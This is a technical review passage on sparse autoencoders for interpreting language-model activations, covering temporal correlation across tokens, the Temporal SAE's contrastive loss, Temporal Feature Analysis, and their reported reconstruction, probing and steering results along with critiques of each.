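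The correction made reconstruction slightly worse when the earlier latents came from the shuffled texts and the activations to be reconstructed still came from natural documents. Adding parameters therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself. But because the control latents came from unrelated text, this result doesn't show that a document-wide topic is responsible. The previous token in a natural document usually belongs to the same sentence, and that alone might explain the gain at lag one.

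An improvement of less than 1% is consistent with context explaining up to 80% of the variance, because the current activation already contains most of the information from its context, and the SAE reconstructs much of it without using earlier tokens. The correction can only reduce the remaining error. Between 76% and 91% of the fitted weights at lag one were positive, so when a latent was active on one token, the correction usually added more of the same direction on the next. One likely reason is that some features are still present but too weak to be among the roughly 20 active latents.

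### Longer memory in deeper layers

Both studies used layers near the middle of Gemma. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, compared layers. After centring the activations φ and scaling them to a mean squared length of one, they calculated the average dot product between two positions:

c(τ) = E[φ(T−τ) · φ(T)]

They began with an artificial language in which they knew every hidden variable. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. Rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens therefore produces two of them, and symbols at the next three levels produce four, eight and sixteen. If a layer represents a hidden symbol throughout the span of tokens it produces, c(τ) should stay high within that span and drop where it ends.

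A five-block transformer trained to nearly the best possible loss largely showed this pattern. In layer 3, the autocorrelation fell by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8, where the spans of two hidden symbols end. In layer 4, the representations of the relevant symbols accounted for 55–95% of the autocorrelation within their spans. These drops appeared one after another during training, as the model learned each level of the hierarchy.

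The autocorrelation stopped growing before the last layer. Layer 4 had the same steps as layer 3, but its values were two to four times lower, and layer 5 mostly represented upcoming tokens. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of activations on natural text in five open models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. In shallow layers, the autocorrelation vanished within a few tokens, while in the deepest layers it had a flat tail across the whole context. The tail comes from an offset shared by all tokens in a text, since shuffling the tokens within each text preserved the tail and subtracting each text's mean activation removed it. After this subtraction, the total autocorrelation grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off.

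Some of the growth in autocorrelation with depth may not require learning. In the untrained version of the synthetic model, the autocorrelation was the same at every lag and rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Its attention weights were nearly uniform, so each block added an average of the preceding context to every position. Training removed almost all of this component from the synthetic model, but a flat tail that grows with depth is still not enough evidence of learned concepts, since it can appear without training.

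Cagnetta and Acevedo also counted how many tokens in a row each SAE latent stayed active. Among the 1,000 most active latents per layer of Gemma 2 2B, the mean run rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. With shuffled tokens it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the increase depends on word order and not only on how often latents fire. A run of 1.8 tokens is still far shorter than the hundreds of tokens over which Luo and colleagues detected persistence. The two studies used different SAEs and different measures, and an activation can keep an elevated component along a direction after the corresponding latent has fallen below its threshold. Some latents also flickered, and typically 5–11% of a latent's runs ended with exactly one inactive token before the latent became active again.

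To test whether persistent latents contribute to autocorrelation, the researchers removed the direction of one such latent from the activations during its longest runs. This lowered the autocorrelation within those runs by 3–13%, depending on the model and the text. Removing a control latent, which was active but not persistent, changed it by at most 0.7%. Part of this difference is expected, because a component contributes to the dot product only if it is present at both positions. The persistent latents were also stronger in the one case where the researchers compared sizes. On Gemma 2 9B, removing a persistent latent took away about four times as much of the activation's squared length as removing a control latent.

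### The prior in the standard objective

The SAE loss ignores this structure because it treats tokens as independent. Lubana and colleagues derive that assumption by treating the code as an unknown quantity to infer from the activation. By Bayes' rule,

−log P(f | x) = −log P(x | f) − log P(f) + constant

If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise with variance one half in each dimension, the first term on the right is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², apart from a constant. The second term equals the usual sparsity penalty λ Σ fᵢ if the prior probability of a code is proportional to exp(−λ Σ fᵢ). Minimising the SAE loss then amounts to finding the most probable code. For a text of T tokens, the penalties add up, so the prior probabilities multiply:

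P(f(1), …, f(T)) ∝ exp(−λ Σᵢ fᵢ(1)) × … × exp(−λ Σᵢ fᵢ(T))

The prior is independent across tokens, and it is also the same at every position because the factors all have the same form. Suppose one latent for plant biology is active at strength 1 on ten consecutive tokens, which gives a penalty of 10λ. The penalty is also 10λ if ten unrelated latents are each active at strength 1 on a different one of those tokens, so the prior does not favour the steady explanation over the changing one.

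The same argument applies to the number of active latents. TopK keeps this number constant. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let it vary, but its prior distribution is the same at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues say that SAEs therefore assume roughly constant sparsity, which conflicts with the rising intrinsic dimension. This criticism applies best to TopK, since a BatchTopK SAE can still activate more latents on later tokens if the latents' provisional values are higher there.

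The prior does not force the learned codes to be independent. Identical activations get identical codes under any prior, and Luo and colleagues found persistence in SAEs trained without token order. The prior has more influence when several codes could explain the same activations, as in the toy model, where either "red circle" or "red" and "circle" would fit. There, the standard loss favors the code with the lowest loss on each token, even if another would stay the same for longer.

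Lubana and colleagues also looked for a bias in trained SAEs. They split the activations from short stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of about equal energy. They then compared each part with the SAE codes using centered kernel alignment, a 0-to-1 measure of how similarly two representations arrange the same tokens. Three standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. Their codes thus reflect the slow part less well, although a low score doesn't mean the information is missing.

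### How a small budget breaks up smooth change

A limit on the number of active latents can also make codes jump while the activations change gradually. Suppose the activations near some point vary smoothly in m independent ways, and the SAE may use K latents per token. Reconstructions from a fixed set of K latents can vary in at most K independent ways. If K is smaller than m, that set can't capture all the variation, so an accurate SAE has to use different sets for nearby activations. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching, since the support of a code is its set of active latents.

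For example, the surface of a ball has two dimensions, so m = 2. Suppose that K = 1, the ball has radius one and the decoder bias is at its centre. Each latent can then reconstruct points only along one ray from the centre, and a point on the surface 10 degrees away from that ray has a squared error of about 0.03. To keep the error below this level everywhere, the SAE must divide the surface into at least 132 patches, each with its own latent. An activation that moves smoothly across the surface switches latents at every boundary between patches. Two points on either side of a boundary may be almost identical, but their codes have no latent in common, and no latent represents either of the two quantities that vary.

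The main text states the result for K ≤ m, but the proof covers only K < m. A flat sheet is a counterexample when K = m = 2, because two latents whose directions lie along the sheet can reach every point near one where both are active. The argument also requires the permitted error to be small compared with the region, since a single fixed code is accurate enough for activations that barely differ. The two sets of latents can differ by as little as one latent, so with K = 20, replacing one and keeping the other nineteen counts as a switch.

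Lubana and colleagues suggest that this mechanism contributes to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents divide up one general feature. They also expect it to obscure temporal structure as the intrinsic dimension rises while the budget stays fixed. But the proposition concerns how many ways an activation can vary near a single point, and the measured dimension describes variation between texts. For example, one hundred tight, well-separated clusters could have an intrinsic dimension of 100 with almost no variation within each cluster. The measurements therefore don't establish that switching becomes more common later in a text.

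### Slow components and useful concepts

A component that persists over time isn't necessarily a concept that people want to find. A text's language, format and writing style can stay constant throughout, just like its topic, and all of them contribute to the shared offset that Cagnetta and Acevedo found. If these features never change within a text, their autocorrelations are equal at every lag, so methods such as SOBI can't separate them. Token order could be used to detect that something in the activation is constant, but not to identify which part of it is the topic.

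Slow latents are not necessarily easier to interpret either. For the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, a language model wrote descriptions of latents and then used them to predict where the latents would fire. On Gemma, its predictions scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of latents and 0.89 for the fastest half. The test used each latent's response to the current token rather than its accumulated value, which probably put slow latents at a disadvantage.

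Many useful features change quickly from one token to the next. For example, the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a single token, and a method that favoured slowly changing components everywhere could blur this kind of information.

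## Making neighbouring tokens agree

The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) differs from an ordinary SAE only in its training, so any improvement must come from its loss and the pairs of neighbouring tokens that the loss compares. Bhalla and colleagues presented the method at ICLR in 2026, a year after an earlier version called *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*.

### Two assumptions about text

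Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of how people produce text. In this model, three things determine the next token: the text so far, high-level variables h(t), such as the topic and the speaker's intent, and low-level variables l(t), such as the grammatical gender of a word. A language model that reads the text then represents both sets of variables in its activation, x(t) = g(h(t), l(t)), where g is an invertible function.

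The first assumption is temporal consistency: h(t) is roughly the same for any two tokens in a text. The second is that the high-level variables alone reproduce the activation up to some error ε,

‖g(h(t), 0) − x(t)‖ ≤ ε

and that the low-level variables account for the rest.

The two assumptions are hard to reconcile if taken strictly. If h is constant throughout a text, g(h, 0) is a single vector and every activation in the text lies within ε of it, so no two activations can be more than 2ε apart. Activations on different words differ, so ε can't be very small, but with a large ε the second assumption barely constrains the activations. T-SAE relies on looser versions, in which neighbouring tokens should have similar high-level codes and these codes should reconstruct as much of the activation as they can. Unlike time-contrastive learning, T-SAE comes with no proof that training recovers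 the underlying variables.

### The loss

The first 20% of the latents form the high-level block, which is about 3,300 of the roughly 16,000 latents in the experiments. The other 80% form the low-level block. Let z(t) be the code of the high-level block and W_H the matching columns of the decoder. The reconstruction part of the loss is a Matryoshka loss with two sizes:

‖x(t) − W_H z(t) − b‖² + ‖x(t) − W f(t) − b‖²

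The low-level latents appear only in the second term, so they learn whatever the high-level block leaves over. Nothing requires them to change quickly.

The contrastive part compares N pairs of adjacent tokens, which come from many different texts because training shuffles the pairs. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair i and that of the previous token in pair j. Then

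L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] − (1/N) Σⱼ log [exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

The first half is low if each current token resembles its own previous token more than it resembles the other N − 1 previous tokens, called negatives. The second half compares each previous token with the current tokens in the same way. The total loss includes L with a weight of 1.

Without negatives, the SAE could satisfy the loss with latents that never change. For example, two codes of length one with no active latents in common have a cosine of 0. If the SAE adds a latent with the value 3 on every token, the cosine rises to 0.9, although the new latent contains no information about the text. With negatives, adding this latent doesn't help, because it also raises the similarity to unrelated tokens. The variance constraint in slow feature analysis serves the same purpose.

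Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the current token in the first pair has a similarity of 0.8 to its own previous token and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the previous tokens in the other two pairs. The exponentials are 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11, so the true neighbour has a share of 2.23/4.55 = 0.49, and the loss for this token is −log 0.49 = 0.72. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3 = 1.10. Even with ideal similarities of 1, 0 and 0, it would be 0.55.

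The loss can't get close to zero because latent values are never negative, which keeps the cosines between 0 and 1. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each half of the loss is log 1000 = 6.91 when all codes are identical, and at best it falls to log(e + 999) − 1 = 5.91. Contrastive losses commonly widen this range by dividing the similarities by a small number called the temperature, but the published formula doesn't include one. In their own implementation of T-SAE, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which lowers the minimum for each half to 0.04.

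The temperature also affects which pairs the loss concentrates on. Without one, each half of the loss for a large batch is approximately

log N − (similarity to the true neighbour) + (average similarity to all tokens in the batch)

Bhalla and colleagues derive a similar linear formula in an appendix and suggest it as an alternative for future work, but their published loss already behaves much like it. The loss pulls neighbours together with almost constant force, however similar they already are. It also gives little extra weight to negatives that are easy to confuse with the true neighbour. A negative with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 2.5 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0, whereas at a temperature of 0.1 it would get about 8,100 times the weight.

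Later implementations also weight the reconstruction terms differently. The published formula weights the full and high-level reconstructions equally, while Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both give the full reconstruction a weight of 0.8 and the high-level one 0.2. Results for "T-SAE" in different papers may therefore come from models trained with different losses.

### Which latents the loss favours

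Suppose two neighbouring tokens share a topic latent with the value 3, and each also has its own word latent with the value 2. If all of these latents are in the high-level block, the cosine is 9/13 = 0.69. Moving the word latents to the low-level block raises the cosine to 1 and lowers the contrastive loss by about 0.6 over both halves. The full reconstruction doesn't change, but the high-level block no longer captures the word, which adds 4 to its squared error if the directions are perpendicular. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on the scale of the activations and on how much room the block has. The loss favours sorting latents by how long they last, but a strong word latent can remain in the high-level block.

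Sorting latents into blocks is a different task from finding the right features within a block. The earlier toy model, in which an SAE can learn either colours and shapes or composed features such as "red circle", shows why. Suppose that all of these latents are in the high-level block, and that the four combinations are equally common in a batch of 1,000 pairs. Each half of the contrastive loss then has the following value:

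| What stays the same between neighbouring tokens | True features | Composed features |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, with the shape random | 6.72 | 6.77 |
| Both colour and shape | 6.47 | 6.27 |

If the colour persists while the shape changes, the true features have a slight advantage, because the codes for a red circle and a red square still share the latent for "red". If both persist, the composed features are clearly better, because their codes are just as similar between neighbours and less similar between unrelated tokens. A red circle now shares no latent with a red square from another text.

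Topic, language and writing style usually persist together, so real text often resembles the second row. The contrastive term may then favour one latent for formal medical English over separate latents for medicine and formality. Sparsity also favours composed features in this situation, so the contrastive term would reinforce the error. A batch may also contain two texts about medicine, which the loss treats as negatives even though they share a topic.

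### Reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile and an average of 20 active latents per token. They compared the T-SAEs with a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE that had the same 20–80 split. The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative baseline because it differs from a T-SAE mainly in lacking the contrastive loss.

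Their smoothness score measures a latent's largest change between two adjacent tokens in a text, relative to how much the network's activation changed. It is averaged over texts and over the latents active somewhere in each text, and lower scores mean smoother latents.

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | High-level block | Low-level block | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
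| Pythia, T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The contrastive loss barely worsens reconstruction. On Gemma, it makes the high-level block a third smoother than that of the Matryoshka SAE, but the low-level block becomes rougher and the score for all latents hardly changes. T-SAE therefore seems to mainly redistribute smooth and rough latents between the blocks.

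The smoother high-level block is weak evidence of better features, because the loss trains neighbouring codes to agree and the smoothness score measures much the same thing. Luo and colleagues likewise call these latents smooth by design. Even so, only one of the two T-SAEs they trained showed the effect. On Gemma, their scores for both blocks matched the original study's, but on Pythia the high-level block was rougher than the low-level one, at 0.18 against 0.11.

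The score also counts only the largest jump, so a latent that switches on once and stays on for a whole paragraph can score the same as one that flickers on every other word. Other measures in the appendix cover the entire sequence, but they give different estimates of the effect's size. A wavelet measure, which compares fast with slow variation at several scales, gives 3.85 for T-SAE's high-level block and 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's. A similar measure based on Fourier analysis shows almost no difference, at 0.75 and 0.77.

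The interpretability scores again depend on a language model's descriptions of the latents. The differences between methods are small compared with the scores' standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.17, and Bhalla and colleagues call both the writing and the scoring of the descriptions "highly noisy". T-SAE's latents are therefore no easier to describe than those of the other SAEs, but their descriptions could still refer to more useful concepts.

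Bhalla and colleagues spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and plotted the eight most active latents. Most of T-SAE's latents switched on or off near the boundaries between texts, while the latents of the other SAEs flickered or stayed on throughout. Some of T-SAE's latents remained active after their text had ended. A trained T-SAE encodes each token separately, so it can't have carried these values forward. Either the language model's activations still contained information about the earlier text, as the researchers suggest, or the latents responded to something the texts had in common.

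### Probing for meaning and grammar

Probing provides a more independent test. A probe is a simple classifier whose accuracy shows how easily a given property can be read from the latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes predicted the exam subject as a measure of semantics, which question the token came from as a measure of context, and the token's part of speech as a measure of syntax. Some probes used all latents, while others used only 1, 5, 10 or 20, which the researchers chose by comparing average activations between classes.

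T-SAE did better than both baselines on semantics and context, and lost little or nothing on syntax. The results were similar on Wikipedia and FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by subject, and held for both language models.

The gain on context is less surprising than the gain on semantics. The contrastive loss already rewards codes that match a token with its own text and distinguish it from others, which is nearly the context probe's task. The gain on semantics is stronger evidence because the probe has to find what different questions on the same subject have in common. But subjects may also differ in format. For example, a history question might quote a long source, and a probe could use that to identify the subject without any latent for history.

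Probes on the separate blocks show that T-SAE divides the information between them only partly. The high-level block was better for semantics and context, but both blocks contained about the same amount of syntactic information. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information was in the high-level block. That T-SAE's high-level block keeps syntactic information fits the earlier calculation, in which giving up a word latent increases that block's reconstruction error.

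Bhalla and colleagues also trained a T-SAE on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a fifth of the usual number of steps. Two-dimensional maps of its latents showed clusters like those from the smaller models, but they reported no probing accuracies for this T-SAE.

### How the choice of pair changes the result

In ablations, the researchers changed one part of the Pythia T-SAE at a time. The table shows how each change affected the smoothness of the high-level block and the accuracy of probes that use five latents. For smoothness, a positive number means rougher latents.

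| Change to T-SAE | Smoothness | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random earlier token | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level block of 50% | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| High-level block of 10% | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference instead of the contrastive loss | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The first row gives the full results for the random pairs mentioned earlier, which are up to about 25 positions apart. A simple model shows why the distance matters so much. Suppose one feature's autocorrelation is 0.9 at a lag of one token and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further token, while another's starts at 0.99 and is multiplied by 0.99. For adjacent tokens, the two autocorrelations differ by 0.09, so the loss favours the slower-changing feature only slightly. Averaged over lags of 1 to 24, they are 0.35 and 0.88, a difference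 of 0.53.

Longer gaps therefore favour features that identify the whole passage over features that last for a phrase. However, the semantics score fell by 0.02. If slower features simply captured more meaning, it should have risen along with the context score. Many of the slowest features apparently distinguish one question from another without showing what subject it belongs to.

The better choice of pair depends on the features one hopes to find, and Bhalla and colleagues advise choosing on that basis. Random pairs might be better for tracking which document a passage comes from, while adjacent pairs would be better for studying grammar. A larger high-level block had a similar effect to random pairs, probably because it exposed more latents to the contrastive loss.

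The last row of the table tests whether negatives are useful by replacing the contrastive loss with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes. Reconstruction improved slightly, but semantics and context became much worse. The high-level block also became rougher, even though the new penalty directly discourages change. Its smoothness score would be about 0.16, worse than the 0.12 of a Matryoshka SAE trained without any temporal loss. The researchers say only that this penalty imposes less structure on the high-level block, which doesn't explain the roughness. The table has no error bars, so the changes of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

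### Steering

A latent that stays active throughout a text might also work better for changing what a model writes. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues encoded Gemma's activations, increased one latent, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. Llama 3.3 70B then graded the generated text from 0 to 3, separately for whether it contained the intended concept and for coherence. The researchers compared T-SAE with their own Matryoshka SAE and a public one, using about 30 concepts and nine intervention strengths.

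T-SAE offered the best trade-off between the two grades. In one example, the researchers increased a latent for medical case reports. At the highest strength shown, the model still wrote about a 42-year-old smoker with abnormal chest X-rays, while the corresponding latent in their Matryoshka SAE made it repeat the digits 2 and 5. They attribute the difference to how steering keeps a latent active on many tokens in a row, which in ordinary text is normal for a topic latent but highly unusual for a word latent.

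The choice of latents confounds this comparison, though. The appendix lists 29 latents for each SAE. If the high-level block comes first, as the paper defines it, then judging by their index numbers, 22 of the T-SAE latents are in that block, compared with only 15 of those from the matched Matryoshka SAE. Matryoshka training already favours general latents in the first block, so some of T-SAE's advantage may come from this difference and not from the contrastive loss. Comparing only pairs in which both latents come from the high-level block would help to separate the two explanations.

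The graders also used a different description for each SAE. For one concept, the T-SAE description was "words related to Colorado or colon", while the closest match in the public SAE referred to the state of Ohio. The researchers acknowledge that the public SAE's descriptions were generally narrower and so harder to satisfy.

The same list also shows that the block names are only approximate. The T-SAE latents for vaccines, breastfeeding and metastasis all have numbers in the low-level block, although they clearly concern meaning. A text may mention vaccines in a single sentence, so a latent for that concept need not vary slowly across tokens.

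### A length pattern in preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also used T-SAE to look for patterns in an Anthropic dataset in which people had compared two chatbot replies and chosen the less harmful one. For each of the first 1,000 comparisons, they averaged each latent over the tokens of each reply, then subtracted the chosen reply's average from the rejected reply's.

Many of the latents with the largest differences were ones expected in rejected replies, such as those for crime and violence. Others seemed irrelevant, including latents for transition words, formal language and quotations. The researchers suspected that these reflected length, and the rejected replies were in fact longer, averaging 49.2 tokens against 37.8 (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). The seemingly irrelevant latents also correlated more strongly with the difference in length than the latents for crime and violence did.

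A plausible cause of this pattern is that people often had to choose between a detailed harmful answer and a short, useless one, and preferred the useless one. A model trained on such choices could learn to be brief or evasive as well as harmless. Someone could have found the difference in length without an SAE by counting tokens, but only if they had thought to check, and the T-SAE results gave a reason to do so.

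For comparison, a Matryoshka SAE highlighted latents for bicycle components and data management, which had no obvious connection to the data. But the researchers used the public Matryoshka SAE here instead of the one they had trained under matched conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. T-SAE's fifteen largest differences included shallow latents for phone numbers and the word "the", the kind of latent that motivated the method.

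### Strength and cost

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) examines how strongly to enforce agreement in video. Its contrastive loss pairs the same position in consecutive frames and uses a temperature of 0.1. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 in the raw activations of an image model and 0.277 in the latents of a standard SAE. Adding the contrastive loss raised it slightly, to 0.299. With Matryoshka blocks and a heavier contrastive weight, it reached 0.462, but reconstruction got worse. Changing the temperature led to much the same trade-off as changing the weight.

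The highest correlation exceeds that of the activations, but this doesn't prove that the smoothing was excessive. Each entry of an activation mixes slow and fast features, so a dictionary with many latents for the slow ones would have a higher average correlation even if every latent were correct. The correlation also can't show that the heavier weight found better features, so it gives no basis for choosing the weight. T-SAE's experiments on text used a weight of 1 throughout.

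Wang and colleagues object that, whatever the weight on the contrastive loss, T-SAE must still reconstruct every token, including surface details unrelated to its topic. The contrastive loss also does little to reduce absorption, with T-SAE scoring close to the Matryoshka SAE.

Training also needs more memory, because each batch must include the previous tokens' activations. With the same memory, batches must be smaller, so each pair has fewer negatives. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding blocks for sentences, paragraphs and whole books, but each extra block would further increase the resources needed for training. Once trained, a T-SAE needs no more resources to run than an ordinary SAE of the same size.

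## Separating what context predicts from what is new

T-SAE sorts slow and fast features into two blocks of one sparse code. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which Lubana and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, instead removes the slow part before sparse coding. It predicts as much of each activation as it can from earlier activations in the same text, then applies a sparse encoder to the remainder. The researchers designed TFA to fit the dependence they had measured between tokens, and they took the idea of separating predictable and novel parts from computational neuroscience.

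### From earlier tokens to two codes

TFA first passes the activations through a ReLU layer, which turns the activation of each token s into a non-negative code h(s). An attention layer then compares the current token t with every earlier one and gives each a weight α(t, s). The weights are positive and add up to one. With a single attention head and no biases, this gives

c(t) = Σ α(t, s) V h(s), summed over s < t

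where V is a learned matrix. Decoding c(t) gives a direction in activation space that summarises the context. TFA projects the current activation onto this direction:

p(t) = [x(t) · Wc(t) / ‖Wc(t)‖²] c(t)

This is the predicted code, and Wp(t) is the predicted part of the activation. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then turns the remainder into the new code:

n(t) = TopK(Wᵀ(x(t) − Wp(t)))

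Both codes use the same decoder W. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x(t) − W(p(t) + n(t))‖² + λR(n(t))

where R is a sparsity penalty, which is unnecessary if TopK already limits the number of active latents. Only the new code has to be sparse. The predicted code is dense, since nothing limits how many latents it uses.

By the same Bayesian argument as for an ordinary SAE, this objective assumes that the new codes are independent across tokens. The sum of the predicted and new codes can still be correlated over time, because the predicted code depends on the context. The assumption is therefore weaker than an ordinary SAE's, but it is still doubtful for language, where an adjective makes a noun more likely on the next token. Lubana and colleagues leave relaxing it to future work.

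The name "predicted" can mislead because p(t) depends on the current activation, which influences both the attention weights and the length of the projection. So p(t) is the part of the activation that fits the context in hindsight, not a forecast made before the token arrives.

This example uses the last word of "Plants absorb sunlight". It assumes that the activations contain four features with perpendicular directions of length one, that attention weights the two earlier words equally, that V leaves the codes unchanged, and that the new code may use one latent.

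| | Biology | "Plants" | "absorb" | "sunlight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on "Plants" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation on "absorb" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on "sunlight" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the earlier two | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Predicted part | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.22 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 1 |
| New code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The topic goes almost entirely into the predicted part, which leaves the one sparse latent free for the word "sunlight". An ordinary SAE limited to one latent would have used it for biology and missed "sunlight". TFA's squared error is 0.44, compared with 1 for that SAE. TFA's error comes from traces of the earlier words in the prediction. Training can reduce these traces by adjusting V to pass on the topic and discard the words. With such a V, the reconstruction in this example would be exact.

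### Length and variance

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. The table compares TFA with the BatchTopK SAE, the best of the three, and shows how much each part of TFA contributes.

| Text | Error, BatchTopK | Error, TFA | Predicted share of length | Variance explained, predicted part | Variance explained, new part |
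|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.152 | 0.139 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web pages | 0.139 | 0.139 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.149 | 0.152 | 74% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

TFA reconstructs activations about as well as the BatchTopK SAE. This is somewhat surprising, because the predicted code gives TFA extra capacity that the sparsity limit doesn't count. But it fits the earlier evidence that using previous context does little to improve an SAE's reconstruction.

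The predicted part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains little of the variance, because variance measures only departures from the average. Suppose activations alternate between (4, 1) and (4, −1). If the predicted part is always (4, 0) and the new part is (0, 1) or (0, −1), the predicted part has 80% of the summed length and explains none of the variance. Dropping the predicted part would still ruin the reconstruction. Real activations also have a large average, which is easy to predict from context.

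Lubana and colleagues say that the 80% agrees with their earlier projection experiment, in which context captured up to 80% of the variance, but TFA's 80% is a share of length. Its predicted part captures only 11% to 17% of the variance. The projection could fit its weights to each activation separately, whereas TFA has to obtain them from a learned attention rule that works for every text.

The researchers also report that the errors of the two parts are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.02) and infer that the parts capture different information. But the projection largely guarantees this result, because it leaves a remainder perpendicular to the predicted part.

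The objective doesn't ensure that everything predictable ends up in the predicted code, because the loss depends only on the sum of the predicted and new parts. In a version trained with no new code, the predictions explained 29% to 40% of the variance, more than twice as much as the predicted part explains in the full method. Some of what the full method assigns to the new code can therefore be predicted from the context.

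The same indifference makes training unstable. At first the new code does most of the reconstruction, because it is easier to learn. As the dictionary improves, the predicted code takes over. In some runs, the new code then suddenly took over again and made the predicted code useless. This happened rarely with Gemma but often with Llama 3.1 8B, where switching from TopK to BatchTopK solved it. Lubana and colleagues propose two losses as a more principled remedy. One would make the predicted part reconstruct the activation by itself, and the other would make the new part reconstruct only the remainder.

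In layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the network, the new part dominated. The researchers suggest that deep layers discard context to settle on the next token. However, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation in deep layers levels off instead of disappearing, so the competition during training may partly explain this dominance.

### Slow components and events in stories

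Lubana and colleagues tested whether the split follows timescale by comparing each code with the slow and fast parts of the activations, as they had done for standard SAEs. The predicted code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while the SAEs had scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part. The new code scored 0.19 for the slow part and 0.75 for the fast part.

This is a much cleaner separation than T-SAE's two blocks achieve, but some of it follows from the architecture. A weighted average over many earlier tokens changes slowly regardless of what those tokens contain. With equal weights on the last 20 activations, for example, each step replaces only one of the 20. A plain running average of the activations would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the learned attention adds.

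The smoothness is also visible in plots. Lubana and colleagues used UMAP to project the codes for a short story into three dimensions and measured tortuosity, which is higher the more a path winds. For one story about a boy who finds a case of jewels, the predicted code scored 2.8, compared with 86.9 for TopK and 1,069 for BatchTopK. The raw activations scored 76.9, so a faithful code for the whole activation should probably wind as well. UMAP distorts distances, so the exact values are hard to interpret.

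For a more quantitative test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. In one, two girls are counting stars in a field when one opens her laptop and the text turns into Python. The researchers subtracted the average code and compared pairs of tokens by cosine similarity. For the predicted code, similarity was substantially higher within events than between them. For the new code and the standard SAEs, similarity between tokens was generally low.

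Distance in the text could explain part of this gap. In a 150-token story with three equally long events, two tokens from the same event are about 17 positions apart on average, and two from different events about 67. Any code that changes steadily through the text would therefore appear to detect events. Comparing pairs at equal distances, with and without a boundary between them, would remove this confound.

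There is some evidence that TFA captures more than drift. Its attention maps contain blocks that correspond to parts of events, so the attention weights seem to depend on content as well as distance. The version without a new code also produced event blocks, but they were less clear. Results on Llama looked similar, but the researchers treat them as a rough impression because the SAEs for that model had not finished training.

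Adding noise to the activations merged the blocks in the predicted code into larger ones, which Lubana and colleagues take as a sign of structure at several scales. TFA's reconstruction also worsened more slowly than the SAEs' did. Averaging provides some of this robustness automatically, because an equal average over 25 tokens reduces independent noise to a fifth of its original size.

### Ambiguous sentences and an invented map

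A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb, but most readers first take "the old man" as a unit. GPT-5 generated 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes separately over each sentence's subject, verb and object, and measured how similar the verb's code was to the other two.

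Lubana and colleagues reasoned that the model must keep both readings open until the object appears. A code that reflects this should show the same similarity between verb and subject in both kinds of sentence, and a higher similarity between verb and object. The predicted code shows this pattern. Its verb–subject similarities are 0.44 and 0.47 for the two kinds of sentence, compared with 0.05 and 0.44 for BatchTopK. Clustering the tokens of individual sentences also gave groupings closer to the correct structure with the predicted code than with the SAEs.

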